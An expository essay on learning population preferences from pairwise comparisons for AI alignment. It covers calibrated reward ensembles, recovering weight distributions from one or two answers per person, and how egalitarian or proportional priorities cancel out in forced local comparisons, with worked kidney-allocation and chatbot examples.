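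Designers could also use several reward functions instead of one to represent everyone. A reward function scores each response to a prompt, and developers use it to train a language model. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) accept that the true distribution of preferences can't be recovered without knowing who gave which answer. They instead look for any collection of reward functions that reproduces the percentage of people who preferred each response in a pair. Each function acts as an imaginary rater who always prefers the response it scores higher.

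Each function in the collection has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The collection is perfectly pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer a short answer to a long one, functions with a total weight of 0.7 must score the short answer higher. For approximate calibration, Halpern and colleagues average the squared gap between the weight and the share over prompts and pairs. They call a collection ε-pairwise calibrated if this average is at most ε, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of about ten percentage points.

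Perfect calibration for n responses to one prompt requires at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 functions, or seven for four responses. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find these functions in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science (that P and NP differ) is false.

Approximate calibration needs only on the order of 1/ε functions, however many people or prompts there are. Suppose we draw 25 people at random, as in an opinion poll, and use their preferences as the collection. The expected squared gap for any pair is then at most 1/(4 × 25), or 0.01, so some group of 25 must have an average squared gap of at most 0.01 over all the pairs. This proves that a small collection exists, but a developer with anonymous answers can't build one by copying 25 people's complete preferences.

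Halpern and colleagues therefore build their collections one reward function at a time. They train one, measure which percentages it gets wrong, train another to reduce the remaining error, and then readjust all the weights. They started from an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and tested the method on four datasets, three with human raters and one with simulated raters. On prompts held back from training, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single reward function that always sides with the majority. Improvements tapered off at around six functions.

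That comparison favours the collection, because a single imaginary rater who always gives the same answer can't match a 60-40 split. A Bradley-Terry model with one set of scores also predicts percentages, so beating the imaginary rater doesn't show that several functions predict them better than such a model would. The functions in each collection weren't just copies of one another, since they ranked responses differently.

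Another theorem addresses the worry that a calibrated collection might contain extreme views. It shows that a developer can remove functions from a well-calibrated collection if they disagree with the population much more than the best single function does, with some loss of calibration. This guarantee is weak where people are most divided. In MultiPref, one of the human datasets, an average of 63% of raters side with the majority, so any reward function must disagree with raters at least 37% of the time. If the theorem's cutoff were three times the best achievable rate, a function would have to disagree more than 111% of the time to count as an outlier, which is impossible. A lower cutoff would exclude some functions in principle, but the theorem would then allow such functions to make up more than half of the collection. Where the removal does work, it could remove a genuine minority view,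 since a minority view also appears in this data as frequent disagreement with everyone else.

A perfectly calibrated collection preserves every pairwise majority and every Borda count. If there are only two possible outcomes and the system draws a new function at random for each decision, it will choose each outcome exactly as often as the population would. That could be an improvement on a model that always follows the majority.

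This already fails with three outcomes. The rankings abc and cba, weighted equally, are perfectly calibrated for both the mixed town and the polarized one. A system that picked one of these rankings at random would never give the kidney to b, although a third of the mixed town ranks b first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot guarantee the right shares of first choices, and that learning those shares would require richer questions.

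Calibration also doesn't ensure that anyone holds the views in the collection. In the village where half the people want ab and half want ba, a function that favours a for both goods and another that favours b for both are perfectly calibrated if they have equal weights. Each function is a coherent point of view, and a developer might train a separate model on each and let the villagers choose between them. But each model would give both goods to the same recipient, which no one in the village wants.

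## When a population's distribution can be recovered

If preferences can take any form, single anonymous answers cannot determine their distribution. But preferences usually have some structure. Someone who chooses one kidney patient over another because he has waited longer will probably care about waiting time in the next pair too, so one answer is evidence about that person's other answers. With enough structure, a learner can recover the whole preference distribution from very few answers per person.

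In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study the model designers most often assume, in which each person values an outcome by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the outcome with the highest average value, but not to determine how widely people's weights vary. Two comparisons per person, or one that also reports the strength of the preference, determine the entire distribution of weights. Like other linear models, theirs leaves out people whose preference in one case depends on what the rule does in other cases.

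### People as directions

In this model, a person's answer depends only on the feature difference, which is the list of one outcome's features minus the list of the other's. Suppose patient A is ahead of patient B by 0.5 on expected benefit and behind by 0.4 on waiting time. The feature difference is (0.5, −0.4). Someone with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 values it at 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4, or −0.02, so she chooses B. In general, a person with weights w says yes to a feature difference q, meaning that she chooses the first outcome, if

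w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_dq_d ≥ 0

Weights can be negative here, since some people may want less of a feature. Doubling all of someone's weights would not change any of her answers, so Ge and colleagues scale every list of weights to length 1 (the squares of the weights sum to 1). With two features, each person is then a point on a circle. Each question corresponds to a line through the centre, and a person's answer shows which side of the line she is on.

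The scaling counts a person who cares intensely about every feature the same as one who hardly cares about any of them. The model also assumes that the designer can find or invent a pair of outcomes that differ in any given direction. This may be realistic for generated text, but a hospital can't invent patients. Ge and colleagues therefore regard their positive results as an upper limit on what comparisons can achieve, whereas their impossibility results still hold when fewer questions are available.

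### The average from one answer each

Because values are weighted sums, an outcome's average value across the population is its value under the average weights. A designer who wants to maximize average value therefore needs to know only the average weights about the population.

The case of one person shows how single answers can reveal the average weights. If she were asked about differences of length 1 in every direction, she would say yes to those in the half of the circle centred on her own weights. When we average all the differences, counting each no as zero, the sideways parts cancel and the result points along her weights. Its length is a known constant c_d that depends on the number of features d (for two features, it is 1/π, or about 0.32), so dividing by c_d gives her weights.

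We can take averages in any order, so the calculation still works if each question goes to a different person. It then gives the average weights of the population:

average weights = (1/c_d) × average over all directions q of (share saying yes to q) × q

A population's distribution of preferences can sometimes be recovered from pairwise comparisons, even though Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by average value when comparisons have hidden context. In their Pell Grant example, suppose an assistant's responses have two features: how much they tell applicants about the grant and how much other advice they give. High-income applicants, 80% of the total, give the first a weight of −0.1 and the second a weight of 0.995. The other 20% give them weights of 0.9 and 0.436. If we ask whether to add information about the grant and change nothing else, 80% say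 no. Yet the average weight on that information is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.10, so adding it raises average value.

Other comparisons show how strongly each group feels. The high-income applicants wouldn't give up even a fifth as much other advice to avoid hearing about the grant, while the low-income applicants would give up more than an equal amount to hear about it. Unlike a single question, a range of trade-offs can measure the strength of people's preferences, provided that the same weights determine all of their answers.

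The equal scaling still matters. If high-income applicants cared three times as much about everything, their weight on the grant would be −0.3, and the average would fall to −0.06. Leaving the grant out would then be better on average, but every answer would be the same as before.

The number of people needed is modest. It grows in proportion to the number of features and quadruples when the acceptable error in the average weights is halved. Ge and colleagues also extend the result to people whose answers vary randomly according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

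### The spread from two answers each

A designer may also care about inequality. Ge and colleagues consider, for example, risk-adjusted welfare, which is an outcome's average value minus some multiple α of the standard deviation of its value across people. To calculate it, we need the second moment of the weights, which is the population average of the product of each pair of weights, including each weight multiplied by itself. From the second moment and the average weights, we can calculate how much each weight varies and whether people who care about one feature tend to care about another.

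A population's distribution of weights can't be recovered from one answer per person. For example, half the people in one population might have weights (1, 0) and the other half (−1, 0), while in a second population the weights point in every direction equally often. Both populations would split evenly on every comparison, so single answers couldn't distinguish them.

| | Two camps | Every direction |
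|---|---|---|
| Average value of any outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation for outcome (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation for outcome (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Yes to any one feature difference | 50% | 50% |
| Yes to both (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 50% | 25% |

Each individual comparison splits both populations evenly, if we assume that the two camps toss a coin when the difference is (0, 1), about which they are indifferent. Ge and colleagues avoid such ties by spreading each camp out slightly. But with α = 1, a designer facing the two camps should choose (0, 1), which scores 0, over (1, 0), which scores −1. If the weights point in every direction, both outcomes score −0.71 and the choice doesn't matter.

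A second question distinguishes the populations. In the population with two camps, people with weights (1, 0) say yes to both (1, 1) and (1, −1), and people with weights (−1, 0) say no to both, so half the population says yes to both. In the other population, only people whose weights lie in the quarter of the circle between (1, 1) and (1, −1) say yes to both.

The general method turns each answer into a very rough estimate of the person's weights, q/c_d if she says yes and zero if she says no, and then multiplies estimates together. If two estimates come from the same person's answers to independently chosen questions, their product equals, on average, the product of her weights. If they come from different people, it equals, on average, the product of the population's average weights, which is zero in both of these populations. The learner therefore needs to know which two answers came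 from the same person, but not who that person is.

By the same reasoning, three answers from each person give the average of every product of three weights, and k answers give the average of every product of k weights. Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person are enough to recover all of these averages.

The proof uses the fact that people with opposite weights, w and −w, always give opposite answers. Quantities such as w₁ and w₁³ change sign between these two people, and single answers determine the population average of every polynomial with this property. Single answers don't directly determine the averages of quantities such as w₁² and w₁⁴, which are the same for both people. But w₁⁴ is w₁ times w₁³, so we can use a person's first answer to estimate w₁ and her second to estimate w₁³, then multiply the estimates and average over the population. Every remaining polynomial splits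 in a similar way. Together, the averages of all polynomials in the weights determine the distribution.

A ranking of three responses can also provide the two linked answers, because it shows how the same person compares the first response with the second and the second with the third. Keertana Chidambaram, Karthik Seetharaman and Vasilis Syrgkanis argued in 2025, using a different model, that such three-way preferences are necessary.

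Three-way rankings were not enough in the earlier example from Li and colleagues, where raters disagreed about A versus B and about C versus D. Under the linear model, the designer could write a new response, E, that differs from B in the same way that D differs from C. Each rater's ranking of A, B and E would then reveal both of their opinions. This works only if raters judge the difference between B and E exactly as they judge the difference between C and D.

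### When nobody has opposite weights

The same proof implies that single answers determine only the share of people whose weights point in each direction minus the share whose weights point the opposite way. People with opposite weights cancel out, much as opposite rankings did in the polarized and mixed towns.

If no two people have opposite weights, nothing cancels, and single answers determine the whole distribution. No two people can have opposite weights when all the weights lie strictly within one half of the space. The econometricians Eric Gautier and Yuichi Kitamura used such a half-space condition in 2013 for models of choice between two options. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Ge and colleagues, because their example consists of two opposite camps.

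The condition is often plausible. Few people would count a higher expected benefit or a longer wait against a kidney patient. With only these two features and no negative weights, we can recover the distribution from a series of percentages. In active learning, trade-off questions tested whether one person's weight on a feature was above 0.5 or 0.75 (with weights that sum to 1). Here we can use the same questions but put each one to different people. If the answers show that 70% of people put a weight above 0.5 on benefit and 40% put a weight above 0.75 on it, then 30% lie in between. More trade-offs give a finer picture, even though nobody answers more than one question.

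A designer can also check the condition by looking for a pair where everyone strictly prefers the same outcome, because all the weights then lie on the same side of the line defined by that comparison. Real answers are never quite unanimous, because a few people will pick the worse patient by mistake. It would be hard to tell these careless people from a small group with unusual weights.

Nash welfare is the average logarithm of people's values for an outcome, so it penalizes outcomes that leave anyone with very little. Logarithms exist only for positive numbers, so in Ge and colleagues' model Nash welfare is defined only for an outcome that everyone values above zero. If such an outcome exists, all the weights lie in one half of the space. Single comparisons then determine the distribution, though they may be a very inefficient way to estimate it. Ge and colleagues nonetheless list Nash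 welfare among the objectives that one comparison per person cannot generally support.

### Lines that miss the centre

Opposites cancel because every comparison divides people by a line through the centre of the circle. We can avoid the problem by asking questions that divide people by lines that don't pass through the centre.

One way to recover the distribution is to ask for a graded answer, which is whether a person prefers the first outcome by at least some threshold τ. In the model, she says yes if her weighted sum is at least τ, where τ is between 0 and 1 and the feature difference has length 1. The designer therefore has to control the size of the difference as well as its direction. With τ = 0.6, half the people in the two camps say yes to (1, 0) and none say yes to (0, 1). If the weights are instead spread evenly over all directions, about 30% say yes to any difference. Ge and colleagues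 prove that for almost every threshold, one graded answer per person identifies the whole distribution.

The word "almost" is needed because recovery fails at some thresholds, such as τ = 0.5 with two features. At that threshold, a person says yes if her weights are within 60 degrees of the feature difference, so each question covers a third of the circle. If the population consists of three equal camps, 120 degrees apart, every question covers exactly one camp (unless two of them sit right at its edges), and a third of the people say yes. The same happens when people's weights are spread evenly around the circle, so we can't distinguish the three opposed camps from an even spread. At τ = 0.6 we can, because some questions fall between the camps and nobody says yes to them.

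Any threshold between 0 and 1 is enough to recover the average weights and the second moment, and the blind spots affect only finer details. But a threshold near a blind spot may require data from a great many people, and Ge and colleagues leave the number for future work. The model also assumes that everyone means the same thing by a strong preference, but people may differ in how readily they call a preference strong.

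The distribution can also be recovered when each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever outcome is closer to it. Suppose each person thinks some age is best for a recipient. Someone who prefers a 40-year-old to a 60-year-old has an ideal below 50, and someone who prefers a 60-year-old to an 80-year-old has an ideal below 70. By varying the two ages across people, we can learn the share whose ideal is below any given age, and so the whole distribution, even if each person answers only one question.

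With several features, each comparison divides the space halfway between the two outcomes, and the designer can put the dividing line anywhere by choosing which outcomes to compare. A 1936 theorem by Harald Cramér and Herman Wold then implies that the percentages of people on each side of all possible lines determine the distribution. In 2024, Gokcan Tatli, Yi Chen and Ramya Vinayak studied what one answer per person can reveal about ideal points.

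### The price of asking little

These results assume unlimited data, and some would need an impractically large amount. For the second moment, two answers per person work well, and the number of people needed grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of features, as it does for the average. Estimating risk-adjusted welfare takes more data, because small errors in a variance can become large errors in a standard deviation. According to the bound Ge and colleagues prove, halving the error can require sixteen times as many people, compared with four times for average value.

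Finer details take far more data to estimate. Suppose we want the average of every product of four weights. With d features, the upper bound on the number of people needed grows roughly with d² if each person answers four questions, but with (d + 1)¹⁴ if each answers only two. For ten features, those factors are 100 and about 380 trillion. A better method might need far fewer people, but a designer who wants more than averages and variances would do well to ask each person several questions, even though two are enough in theory.

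Some goals also need a lot of detail about the distribution. For example, a designer might offer a small set of outcomes and let people pick their favourites, instead of choosing one outcome for everyone. Ge and colleagues show how to choose a nearly optimal set using averages of products of up to roughly 2d/ε weights, where d is the number of features, ε is the acceptable loss, and people's values for the outcomes are at most 1. With ten features and a loss of 0.1, the products have up to about 200 weights. They acknowledge that methods relying on less detail are needed.

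Nash welfare is easier to estimate when people's values don't differ much. If no one values an outcome more than four times as much as anyone else does, the averages of products of up to three weights give its Nash welfare to within 0.01. If the highest value is a hundred times the lowest, averages of products of up to ten weights guarantee only an error below about 0.11.

Linking a person's second answer to their first may take very little work. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models, had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*. That is more than two votes per user on average, and an anonymous label for each user would link that user's votes. The votes would still not cover every direction evenly, because users choose their own prompts.

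### Rankings without features

Sometimes there is no obvious list of features, and the designer wants to know how many people would put each option first. This requires more than one answer per person unless we make assumptions. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* proves that any method of estimating first-choice shares among k options must ask somebody to make at least k − 1 comparisons. For three patients a, b and c, we can ask a person to compare a with b and then compare the winner with c.

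By the same paper's formula, about 960 people answering two questions each are enough to estimate all three shares to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Doing the same for every set of three among ten patients takes about 230,000 people. If people are willing to rank all ten patients, which takes up to 22 comparisons each instead of two, about 1,900 people are enough, and the total number of comparisons falls from 460,000 to about 42,000.

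One comparison per person is enough if preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie in a known order, and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite on either side. Suppose patients a, b and c are 20, 45 and 70 years old, and everyone's preferences are single-peaked by age. Anyone who prefers a to b has a as her first choice. Anyone who prefers b to c has either a or b as her first choice. So

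share with b first = share preferring b to c − share preferring a to b

Given the 50-50 splits of the polarized and mixed towns, the formula implies that nobody ranks b first and that the other two patients each get half the first choices. This is correct for the polarized town, but the mixed town doesn't satisfy the assumption because some of its people rank b last.

One comparison per person is also enough under the Plackett-Luce model, as long as the whole population forms a single group. The percentage of people who prefer each option in a pair gives the options' relative values, and those values give the probability of every ranking. If every comparison splits evenly, all the values are equal and so all six rankings are equally common, which is true of the mixed town but not the polarized one.

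The same percentages are therefore consistent with both assumptions, which lead to opposite conclusions. Knowing that preferences are single-peaked in some order is not enough either. If the researcher thought that a was in the middle, the same calculation would show that nobody ranks a first. According to the paper, researchers rarely know the right order in advance.

Even knowing the right order doesn't always let us recover the full distribution. Suppose four patients are in the order a, b, c, d. In one population, half the people rank them bcad and half cbda. In another, half rank them bcda and half cbad. All four rankings are single-peaked, and both populations have the same pairwise percentages. But everyone who puts b first prefers a to d in the first population and d to a in the second. Single-peaked preferences let us recover first choices in every set of options, but not how those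 choices relate to the rest of a person's ranking.

A shared order can also help when people choose from more than two options. *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) studies people who agree on how options are ordered, for example from cheapest to most expensive, but favour different positions in whatever set they see. Some always take the middle option and others the most expensive. Under some further conditions, a learner who chooses the sets and gets each answer from a randomly drawn person can work out how each group would choose from any set of the same size. This works because people can differ only in the position they favour.

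### Repeating the same question

Asking a person the same question repeatedly can reveal how strongly she feels, if her answers vary as the Bradley-Terry formula describes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* shows when repeated questions are necessary. It drops the assumption of weighted features and allows each user's score for a language model on each task to be any number between 0 and 1. The aim is to rank the models by average score.

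One answer per person may then not be enough to recover even the average preference. Suppose β = 4. In one population, 70% of users score model A higher than model B by 0.25, and 30% score B higher by 1. In another, everyone scores A higher by 0.017. A wins about 51.7% of comparisons in both populations, but A's average lead over B is −0.125 in the first and 0.017 in the second. A second answer from each user distinguishes the two populations, because A wins both times for about 37% of users in the first and 27% in the second.

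Ge and colleagues needed only one answer per person to recover the average, even with Bradley-Terry noise, because weighted features link the answers about different pairs. Here nothing links them, so the extra information has to come from asking the same person about the same pair more than once.

The number of repeats depends on how close the models are. If p is the chance that a given user prefers A, the formula says that A's lead with her is log(p/(1 − p)) divided by β, and the logarithm is a sum of simpler terms:

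log(p/(1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

Here p² is the chance that A wins twice in a row and p³ the chance that it wins three times, so we can estimate each term from streaks in the answers. Because later terms shrink quickly, a few repeats capture most of the sum. Halving the smallest gap between the models' average scores adds only a fixed number of repeats. If we instead fit each user's scores separately and then average them, halving the gap can quadruple the number of repeats needed, because the fitted scores are biased and averaging over more users does not remove the bias.

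The method that needs the fewest comparisons picks the number of repeats at random for each user. It usually stops early and gives more weight to the rare long runs to make up for this. In simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user on average, although a few users had to answer many more. It recovers the ranking by average score but not the distribution of scores. It also requires a user's repeated answers to be independent, but someone who remembers her earlier answer may just repeat it.

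A learner can estimate each user's scores if every user answers several different comparisons and the learner knows who gave each answer. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that every item has a few hidden features and that each user's score is some smooth function of them, which need not be a weighted sum. Users' scores then follow a small number of common patterns, so one user's answers help estimate another's scores, as in a recommendation system. Each user therefore has to answer far fewer questions than if the learner used only her own answers.

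The table below summarizes these conditions. The rows on weighted features also assume the designer can ask about feature differences in every direction.

| Assumption | Data from each person | What unlimited data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | One comparison | Average weights |
| Weighted features | Two linked comparisons | Whole distribution of weights |
| Weighted features | One graded answer | Whole distribution, for almost every threshold |
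| Weighted features, all weights strictly in one half of the space | One comparison | Whole distribution of weights |
| Ideal points, with dividing lines anywhere | One comparison | Whole distribution of ideal points |
| None | Two comparisons, the second involving the first winner | First-choice shares in every set of three |
| Single-peaked preferences in a known order | One comparison | First-choice shares in every set |
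| One Plackett-Luce group | One comparison | Share of people with each ranking |
| One shared order, different favoured positions | One choice from a larger set | How each group chooses |
| Bradley-Terry noise, otherwise unrestricted scores | Repeats of one comparison, more for closer options | Ranking by average score |
| A few hidden features and smooth preferences | Several linked comparisons | Each person's scores, up to a constant |

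## Preferences about the rule as a whole

The preferences discussed so far mostly depend only on the outcomes available in a single case. Many people also care about the overall pattern of a rule's decisions. They may want every region to get its share of kidneys, or object if a rule treats two patients differently who differ only in race. We can't tell from a single case whether a rule satisfies these preferences. Flanigan and Si's first objection to local pairwise comparisons is that these comparisons can distort such preferences or miss them completely.

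Flanigan and Si formalize three examples. Under egalitarianism, a rule's value is how much the worst-off recipient gets from it, on average, over all the cases. Under proportionality, each group has a target share, and a rule loses value according to the squared gap between each group's actual share and its target. Under equal treatment, a rule's value is the fraction of pairs it decides alike, among pairs of cases that differ only in a protected characteristic, such as a recipient's race.

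Unlike risk-adjusted welfare, which depends on how differently people value one outcome, egalitarianism here depends on how much each recipient gets over many cases.

### Gains that change sign

If a priority is perfectly separable, the gain from choosing y over y′ in a case is the same under every background rule. A priority is inseparable in a comparison if the gain is positive under some background rule and negative under another. It is perfectly inseparable if, for some positive number δ, the gain is +δ under half of the background rules and −δ under the other half.

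The sister's wish that neither recipient go without is a simple form of egalitarianism. If the two goods are equally valuable, Flanigan and Si's formula doubles the smaller recipient's share of the benefit, which gives the same values as before: 1 for ab and ba, and 0 for aa and bb. For the first good, the gains are:

| Background rule | Value if a gets the first good | Value if b gets the first good | Gain from choosing a |
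|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ab | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ba | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| bb | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The gain is −1 whenever a gets the second good and +1 whenever b does. The same holds with the two goods swapped, so egalitarianism is perfectly inseparable here, with δ = 1. Proportionality with equal targets has the same pattern, with δ = 0.5.

Equal treatment can be perfectly inseparable too. Suppose a and a′ are alike except for their race, and each competes with a third recipient, b, in a separate case. The rule treats them equally if it chooses both a and a′ or if it chooses b twice. So whether equal treatment favors a over b depends entirely on whether the rule chooses a′ over b. Similarly, a rater who sees a chatbot's reply to one user can't tell from that reply whether another user would have received the same one.

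Egalitarianism is perfectly inseparable under fairly broad conditions, though not all. Flanigan and Si prove that it is inseparable for problems with at least three recipients in which every two recipients compete for every good, every such case has some chance of arising, and people benefit only from the goods they get. For any comparison of recipients a and b, a background rule could give recipient a nothing elsewhere and everyone else at least one good. Whether recipient a ends up with nothing then depends on who gets the good in this comparison, so egalitarianism supports a. If the background rule instead leaves b with nothing elsewhere, egalitarianism supports b.

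The result can fail when a rule allocates aid to groups. If the worst-off person belongs to both candidate groups in every comparison where he appears, he gets the aid either way, so his needs are no reason to prefer one group over the other.

### Evidence that cancels

The sister has to answer a question about the first good without being told what will happen to the second. Flanigan and Si model this with a function that combines a priority's gains under all the background rules into one number. If all the gains are equal, the function must return that gain. Its result also can't depend on which background rule produced which gain, so the person treats all background rules alike. The average and the maximum both satisfy these conditions.

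Their Theorem 3.3 compares a person who has some perfectly inseparable priorities with someone who lacks them but is otherwise the same. The second person's priorities keep their relative weights, scaled up to sum to 1. If the thresholds for indecision are zero, the two people's forced answers differ at most in how noisy they are, so a learner who doesn't know β can't tell the two people apart, however many local comparisons each person answers.

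The sister's egalitarian gains show why. They are −1, +1, −1 and +1 if the first good goes to a, and +1, −1, +1 and −1 if it goes to b. These are the same numbers in a different order, so any function that ignores the order gives the same result for both outcomes. For example, the average is 0 and the maximum is 1 in both cases. Egalitarianism therefore adds equally to the evidence for a and for b, so it does not affect a forced answer, which depends only on the difference between the two totals.

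That leaves the sister's loyalty to her brother, a. Giving him a good raises the value of that priority by 0.5, or 0.15 after we multiply by its weight of 0.3. With β = 10 in the Bradley-Terry formula, she picks him about 82% of the time for either good. Someone who cared only about a, with β = 3, would pick him exactly as often.

If we knew that both had β = 10, we could tell them apart, because the person who cared only about a would pick him more than 99% of the time. But β is normally unknown, so the sister's wavering could just as well be carelessness.

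Nor does it help to know in advance that she might be an egalitarian. Flanigan and Si conclude that the weight on a perfectly inseparable priority could be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1. (In two places they write "separable" where they mean "inseparable".)

Their definition requires all the gains to be the same size, but the proof works whenever every gain has a counterpart of equal size and opposite sign. With two recipients, this is true of any priority under which a rule would be equally good if a and b changed places in every case. If some background rule makes choosing a better by 0.3, the mirror image of that rule makes choosing b better by 0.3. There could be many goods of different sizes, as long as each is worth the same to both recipients. So the answers don't reflect any priority that is impartial between a and b.

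The theorem applies only to forced answers. Suppose instead that the sister could report conflict and judged each outcome by the background rule most favourable to it. Her egalitarianism would then add 0.7 to the totals on both sides, and she might well say she was torn.

### A nearly pure egalitarian

Flanigan and Si next consider what happens when a learner wrongly assumes that all priorities are perfectly separable. They study learners that adopt scores reproducing the answers exactly whenever such scores exist. Standard methods such as maximum likelihood do this when the data are unlimited. Given the sister's answers, such a learner would give a the higher score for both goods and choose the rule aa.

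By her own weighted priorities, aa is worth 0.30 and either balanced rule is worth 0.85, so the regret is 0.55. In general, if she gives egalitarianism a weight of 1 − ε and her brother's interest a weight of ε, the regret is 1 − 3ε/2. The worst rule, bb, has a regret of 1 − ε/2. (The main text of the paper gives 1 − ε for the worst rule, but the appendix derives the correct figure.)

| Weight on egalitarianism | Value of ab or ba | Value of the learned rule, aa | Regret of aa | Regret of the worst rule, bb |
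|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.985 | 0.995 |

The more egalitarian she is, the worse the learned rule is for her. Her answers become noisier as the weight on her brother falls, but with enough data the learner still detects her slight preference for him and gives him everything. Her answers would split evenly on both goods only if that weight were zero.

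It would be strange to defend a rule that leaves b with nothing as her choice when she gives 99% of the weight to avoiding that outcome, even if she doesn't judge rules by this weighted sum.

### Mistaking a target for favouritism

If the gains don't quite balance, some evidence survives, but it can mislead the learner. Suppose an official thinks that a should get 60% of the goods and b 40%, perhaps because a is a food pantry that serves more people. This is her only priority. If p is a's share of the goods, proportionality gives a rule the value

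−(p − 0.6)² − ((1 − p) − 0.4)² = −2(p − 0.6)²

| Rule | a's share | Value |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 100% | −0.32 |
| ab or ba | 50% | −0.02 |
| bb | 0% | −0.72 |

If b gets the second good, giving the first to a raises the value from −0.72 to −0.02, a gain of 0.70. If a gets the second good, giving the first to a as well lowers the value from −0.02 to −0.32, a loss of 0.30. Averaged over the background rules, choosing a gains 0.20. The same is true for the second good, so with β = 10 the official picks a about 88% of the time for each good. The learner therefore chooses aa, although the official would prefer either balanced rule.

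The gain of 0.70 splits into 0.50 + 0.20, and the loss of 0.30 into −0.50 + 0.20. The ±0.50 comes from her wish for a rough balance and cancels out when she averages. This leaves only the 0.20, her slight preference for a, which leads the learner to give a everything.

Her answers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because someone who wanted a to have as much as possible would give the same answers with β = 4. Adding more goods wouldn't help either. With ten equal goods, she could meet her target exactly by giving six to a and four to b. But the average gain from giving any one good to a is still positive, at 0.04, so the learner would give all ten to a.

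Flanigan and Si point out that the learner's error here is misinterpreting the answers, which may contain enough information for someone who knows the official's priorities. The example depends on how she combines the background rules. She would also lean towards a if she used the maximum gain for each outcome, but if she used the minimum, she would find no support for either and would answer at random.

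If a person averages over background rules, some set of scores fits her answers perfectly, whatever her priorities are. The score for an outcome is the weighted value of the rule with that outcome, averaged over all backgrounds. A good fit is therefore not evidence that her priorities are separable.

Other ways of combining background rules can produce answers that no scores fit. Suppose someone wants a, b and c to take turns in that order, then start again. She values a rule at 1 if the next good goes to whoever is next in turn, at 0.5 if it skips one person, and at 0 if the same person gets two in a row. She judges each outcome by the background rule most favourable to it.

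When she compares a and b, b could be better by 1 (if a got the previous good), while a could be better by at most 0.5, so she leans towards b. By the same reasoning, she leans towards c over b and towards a over c. No scores can produce such a cycle. Wanting people to take turns is coherent, but a researcher who saw these answers might conclude that she was confused. Flanigan and Si suggest that inseparable priorities may be one source of the inconsistency researchers find in people's answers.

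### What people picture

Theorem 3.3 assumes that people treat all background rules alike. Nobody can consider every background rule when there are a million of them, so the sister might instead picture something specific, such as the system that already exists. Flanigan and Si report no data on what people picture.

This makes a big difference to what a learner would conclude from her most frequent answers:

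| What the sister pictures | First good | Second good | Learned rule | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All background rules equally | a | a | aa | 0.30 |
| A present system of aa | b | b | bb | 0 |
| A present system of bb | a | a | aa | 0.30 |
| A present system of ab | a | b | ab | 0.85 |

When she has the present system in mind, her egalitarianism affects every answer. If the system gives both goods to a, she would rather give the first good to b, because a would still have the second. For the same reason, she would rather give the second good to b. Either change alone would improve the system, but together they produce the worst rule of the four. If the system were already balanced, her answers would keep it balanced.

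The learner would always find the best rule if the person answering pictured that rule in the background of every question. No single change can improve the best rule, so her answers would match its decisions. But she would have to work out the best rule first, which the comparisons were meant to make unnecessary. She would also have to picture the same rule throughout. If she pictured ab for the first question and ba for the second, she would answer a both times.

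She may instead have only a rough idea of what will happen to the other good. Suppose she thinks that b will get it with probability p and weights the possibilities accordingly. Egalitarianism then adds 0.7 × (2p − 1) to the case for a. This is zero, and the evidence cancels exactly, only if p = 0.5.

However, the learner can't recover the weight without knowing p. An addition of 0.14 could come from a weight of 0.7 and p = 0.6, or from a weight of 0.2 and p = 0.85. If the learner assumes separable priorities, this addition will look like greater loyalty to a.

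The designer can give her some of the background, as the food-donation study did with the time since each recipient's last donation. This covers only the parts of the pattern that the designer thought to describe.

### Judging a decision by the rule behind it

A similar problem can arise even when people know exactly which rule they have in mind. In *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) describe a decision by its case, the rule applied and the outcome. They use "axiom" for any principle that divides decisions into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

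Some axioms depend only on the case and the outcome. For example, an axiom might require the outcome to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Other axioms are about the rule, such as a requirement that it choose a Pareto-optimal outcome in every case. A bad rule might meet the first requirement in one case by luck but fail the second.

Both requirements allow the same outcomes in each case, so cases and their outcomes alone do not determine which requirement a model trained on them should follow. Abramowitz and Mattei observe that this remains true even if the training data include every case.

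They also show that a designer can follow people's judgements in every case and end up with a rule that those people reject. Their example has two cases and four rules, like the problem of the two goods. Suppose a committee accepts giving the first good to a only under the rule aa, and accepts giving the second good to b only under the rule bb. It rejects every other decision. A designer who follows these judgements case by case gives the first good to a and the second to b. This is the rule ab, and the committee accepts no decision made under it.

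Abramowitz and Mattei call this the decision-evaluation paradox. It cannot arise from an axiom that depends only on the rule, or only on the case and the outcome. The committee's axiom depends on both the rule and the case, because it requires a different rule in each case.

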